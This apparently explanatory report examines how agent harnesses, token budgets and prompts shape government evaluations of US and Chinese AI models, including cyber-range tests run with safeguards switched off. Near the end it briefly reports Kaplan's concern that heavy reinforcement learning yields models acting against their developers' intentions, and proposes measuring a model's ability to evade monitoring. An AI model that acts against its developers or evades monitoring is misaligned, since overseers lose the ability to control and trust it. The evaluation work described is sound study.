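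The AI Office could reduce both problems by requiring results from both an official harness and the model's native one, and letting the evaluator modify either. If a model scored much lower in its native harness than in the official one, the provider would have to explain why. If it scored much higher, the office would know that its own harness understated the model's capabilities. Low scores in both would be more reassuring, but someone misusing the model might still find a third harness that works better. The provider would therefore still need the safety margin that the Code requires for under-elicitation.

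## Government testing in the United States and Britain

The US government already has something like the official harness that the EU's AI Office may be building. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), runs American and Chinese models in the same neutral harness and estimates how many months behind the Chinese models are. Politicians use the results. When CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025, NIST quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

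### How CAISI tests Chinese models

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the best US models. Three of the nine benchmarks needed an agent: SWE-bench Verified; CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 security puzzles; and PortBench, an unpublished test in which the agent rewrites a command-line program in another programming language. CAISI ran every model on these three in the simple ReAct loop that comes with Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software.

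Every model also had the same budget per task, 500,000 "weighted tokens" for SWE-bench Verified and a million for the other two. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the formula:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

This is fairer than a plain token count because text that the harness resends at every step counts very little toward the budget. Over 100 steps, a preamble as long as Claude Code's (16,600 tokens) would use about 37,000 weighted tokens, or 7% of the SWE-bench budget. But output counts in full, so a model that reasons at length reaches the limit in fewer steps. At 5,000 output tokens per step, the SWE-bench budget lasts fewer than 100 steps. CAISI ran DeepSeek at its maximum reasoning setting and doesn't report how many runs reached the limit.

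CAISI did adjust some settings for each model. It hosted DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models on its own servers and followed the developers' recommendations on context length, system prompt, randomness and whether to keep the model's earlier reasoning. Keeping the reasoning matters, since discarding it badly hurt GPT-5.6 Sol's performance on ARC-AGI-3. To check for errors, CAISI reproduced the score DeepSeek reported on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions. This is a good check on the hosting, but it can't show whether ReAct suits the model, because answering the questions doesn't require an agent.

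### What the eight-month gap depends on

The table gives CAISI's scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro and two US models. The last column is calculated from them.

| Benchmark | Type | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek minus Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Agent | 71% | 46% | 32% | −14 |
| PortBench | Agent | 78% | 60% | 44% | −16 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Agent | 81% | 79% | 74% | −5 |
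| ARC-AGI-2 | Puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% | −17 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79% | 72% | 74% | +2 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96% | 91% | 90% | −1 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% | +5 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% | +1 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% | +2 |

CAISI turns such scores into a single ability estimate with a method from educational testing. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of success depends only on the difference:

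probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 800, Opus 4.6 scores 999 and GPT-5.5 scores 1,260, so Opus's odds on a given task are about three times DeepSeek's. CAISI's statistical model assumes that this ratio is the same for every task and has no term for an interaction between AI model and harness. If ReAct suits one AI model badly, the method treats the lost performance as lower ability.

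CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek's model is close to its estimate for GPT-5, which came out about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing any results, so it did not pick the ones where DeepSeek did badly. But DeepSeek's model and Opus 4.6 are about equal in science and mathematics, so the gap between them comes from four benchmarks, three of which CAISI ran in ReAct. DeepSeek's score on the security puzzles is also estimated from only some of the tasks.

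Suppose that ReAct lowered DeepSeek's scores by ten points on each agent benchmark and did not affect the US models. After correcting for this, DeepSeek would trail Opus 4.6 by 4 points on the security puzzles and 6 on PortBench, and lead it by 5 on SWE-bench Verified. DeepSeek would still trail GPT-5.5 by 29 points on the security puzzles and 24 on PortBench, and it would still trail Opus by 17 on ARC-AGI-2. A harness effect of that size could therefore shorten the estimated lag by months, but it would not change the conclusion that DeepSeek V4 Pro was behind the best US model.

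The error could also go the other way. In Starace's GAIA experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 did worst with a different ReAct harness, scoring up to 28 points lower than with the other two harnesses. If Inspect's version lowers Claude's score more than DeepSeek's, the true lag is longer.

The 66-pairing grid offers a partial check with newer US models. On Terminal-Bench 4, DeepSeek V4 Pro was far behind Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra in all four shared harnesses, including DeepSeek's own. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 also trailed GPT-6 Astra in all four, but it ranged from 16 points behind Opus 5 to 8 points ahead. So a Chinese model may trail the best American model in every harness even if its ranking against the second-best changes with the harness.

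CAISI's cost comparison is more fragile. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. Liu and Han found that changing the harness could triple or quadruple one model's cost while barely changing another's, which is more than enough to reverse such differences on the agent benchmarks.

### A vendor's prompt for GLM-5.2

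In July, CAISI rated GLM-5.2 about equal overall to GPT-5.2, which was about six months older, and about equal in cybersecurity to Claude Opus 4.6, which was about four months older. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2 was between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. CAISI disagreed because GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, where even Opus 4.6 had scored 60%.

On SWE-bench Verified, GLM-5.2 was only about four points behind Opus 4.6. Both benchmarks ran in ReAct, so if ReAct lowered all of GLM's scores by a similar amount, that wouldn't explain why the gap is much wider on PortBench. CAISI stresses that PortBench is uncontaminated, meaning models can't have seen its tasks in training. That could account for the difference, but so could a poor fit between GLM and ReAct that shows up only on longer or less familiar tasks. Running GLM-5.2 on PortBench in another harness would help distinguish between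 these explanations.

CAISI was more accommodating in mathematics, where it used a three-line prompt from Z.ai on how to format answers. Without this prompt, scores were 5 to 10% lower. GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% on SMT 2025, second of five models, and a score five points lower would have put it last. CAISI doesn't say whether the other models got the same prompt. If a three-line prompt can matter this much on a test with no tools, it is hard to justify using a vendor's prompt for mathematics while leaving its harness out of the coding tests.

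ExploitBench, which measures progress in exploiting known flaws in a web browser's code, was the only agent test that didn't use the standard loop. CAISI adapted ReAct to match the benchmark's public version and limited each task to 300 messages instead of setting a token budget. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 38.1% for Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview.

For the capability tests, CAISI switched off the system-level safeguards of the closed US models, such as filters that block dangerous requests. It did not remove any tendency to refuse that the models had learned in training. Self-hosted Chinese models have no such filters, so switching them off made the test conditions similar for both groups. The US scores therefore measure what the models can do without these safeguards, and the public versions may do less.

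### The joint test of Kimi K3

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results from ExploitBench and from The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each attempt had a limit of 100 million tokens, and the US models again ran without their system-level safeguards.

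| Model | Average step reached, of 32 | Full completions, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Most capable US models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | not given |

The difference between one completion and seven is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02 on an exact test), and the difference between one and six is borderline (p = 0.06). The two institutes do not name the harness in their assessment. This omission matters more for Kimi K3 than for most models, because the repetition detector in OpenHands cut many of Kimi K3's runs short in the 66-pairing grid. A harness could do the same at many points in a simulated attack with dozens of steps. The institutes call the assessment preliminary and estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone.

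GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score also differs between the two reports, from 21.4% on 8 July to 24% in the joint assessment two weeks later. The difference is about two standard deviations, based on the standard error CAISI gives, so it could be due to chance or a change in the setup. Kimi K3 leads GLM-5.2 by 8 points if both ran under the newer conditions, and by over 10 points if Kimi K3's score is compared with GLM-5.2's earlier one.

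The budgets are also hard to compare. A hundred million tokens would come to little more than two million on CAISI's formula if almost all of them were re-sent text. CAISI's own budget was a million weighted tokens, so the gap could be about twofold rather than a hundredfold.

### Guidance for evaluators

NIST has drafted voluntary guidance for such tests, NIST AI 800-2, which covers both language models and agent systems. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft and invited comments until 31 March 2026. In July, NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, published its own best-practice document, which excludes agent evaluations (NAAIMES, 2026). The network says that agent evaluations raise extra problems, including the design of the harness, and refers evaluators to the NIST draft and to a protocol from METR.

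In its work on cheating, CAISI suggests that each benchmark standardize what agents may and may not use, partly to make results easier to compare. That would settle whether an agent may search the web or read a project's history, which changed scores on SWE-Bench Pro. But it wouldn't remove other differences between harnesses, such as how they present errors or shorten a conversation.

### Zero Energy and the two Astra models

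In December 2026, the UK institute published results from Zero Energy, a harder simulated network. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a company network with an expert-reviewed security design and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

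UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do. It also reports that no defenders were active and that a setup error gave the models more starting access than the institute intended. The institute's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra took place between 10 and 13 November, on a version that predated the public release.

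These results are strong evidence for deciding whether the models are dangerous. Twelve successes in twelve runs imply a true success rate of at least 78% with 95% confidence. A single realistic harness is enough to show that a model has an ability, as under the EU's elicitation duties. Sol's failures are weaker evidence about its abilities, because it might have succeeded with another harness or a larger budget.

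Both Astra models have a 100% success rate, so they can be ranked only on time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. A harness can change a model's cost by more than this 2.6-fold difference, so these figures show that the newer model is more efficient only if both used the same harness. Readers would also need to know how many runs didn't finish, why, and whether the medians include them. Individual runs also vary a lot. The five-hour run in Constantin's headline cost $50, less than a third of GPT-6.2 Astra's median, but it was the best of twelve runs and so makes the model look better than it typically is.

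UK AISI expects to test other companies' models on its ranges. If it corrects the access error first, a new Claude or Gemini model will face a harder test than the Astra models did, and a lower score could be due to the correction. If it leaves the error in place, the scores will be comparable but will still come from a network that is easier than intended. Rerunning GPT-6.2 Astra on the corrected network would solve the problem, costing about $170 per run in model usage, a small expense for a range that took five months to build.

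### Perplexity, a measure without a harness

One proposal would avoid harnesses altogether. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time and assigns a probability *p* to each token that actually comes next. Over *N* tokens:

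loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. The model uses no tools and takes no actions, so testers don't have to design a loop or shorten a conversation. To compare two companies' models, they still have to use the same text for both, make sure neither model has trained on it, and adjust for the different ways the models divide text into tokens.

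Under Pachocki's proposal, companies could adopt common limits based partly on this measure, and wait to cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

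The first is that the measure covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and misses the reinforcement learning that follows. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives Kaplan's examples in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would stop GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

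Kaplan also argues that the measure is easy to game, because a developer could change its training at almost no cost so that the loss looks worse while the model remains just as capable. Finally, a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic says that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) also cites Kaplan's point that companies could use a pause in pretraining to find better training methods.

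Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that among open reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability still rises 52% as fast as it does at the open frontier (95% interval 35 to 75%). If that held for closed models, capping perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure the estimate would hold for them, especially if a cap made companies put all their effort into the later stages of training.

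Kaplan's first objection is decisive for comparing agents. Poolside's models learned the conventions of its harness during reinforcement learning, and perplexity does not account for that stage. Two agents built from the same pretrained model would get the same score even if one could barely use its tools. Kaplan would supplement loss with measures of a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Testing a finished model on long tasks still requires someone to choose its harness, tools and budget.
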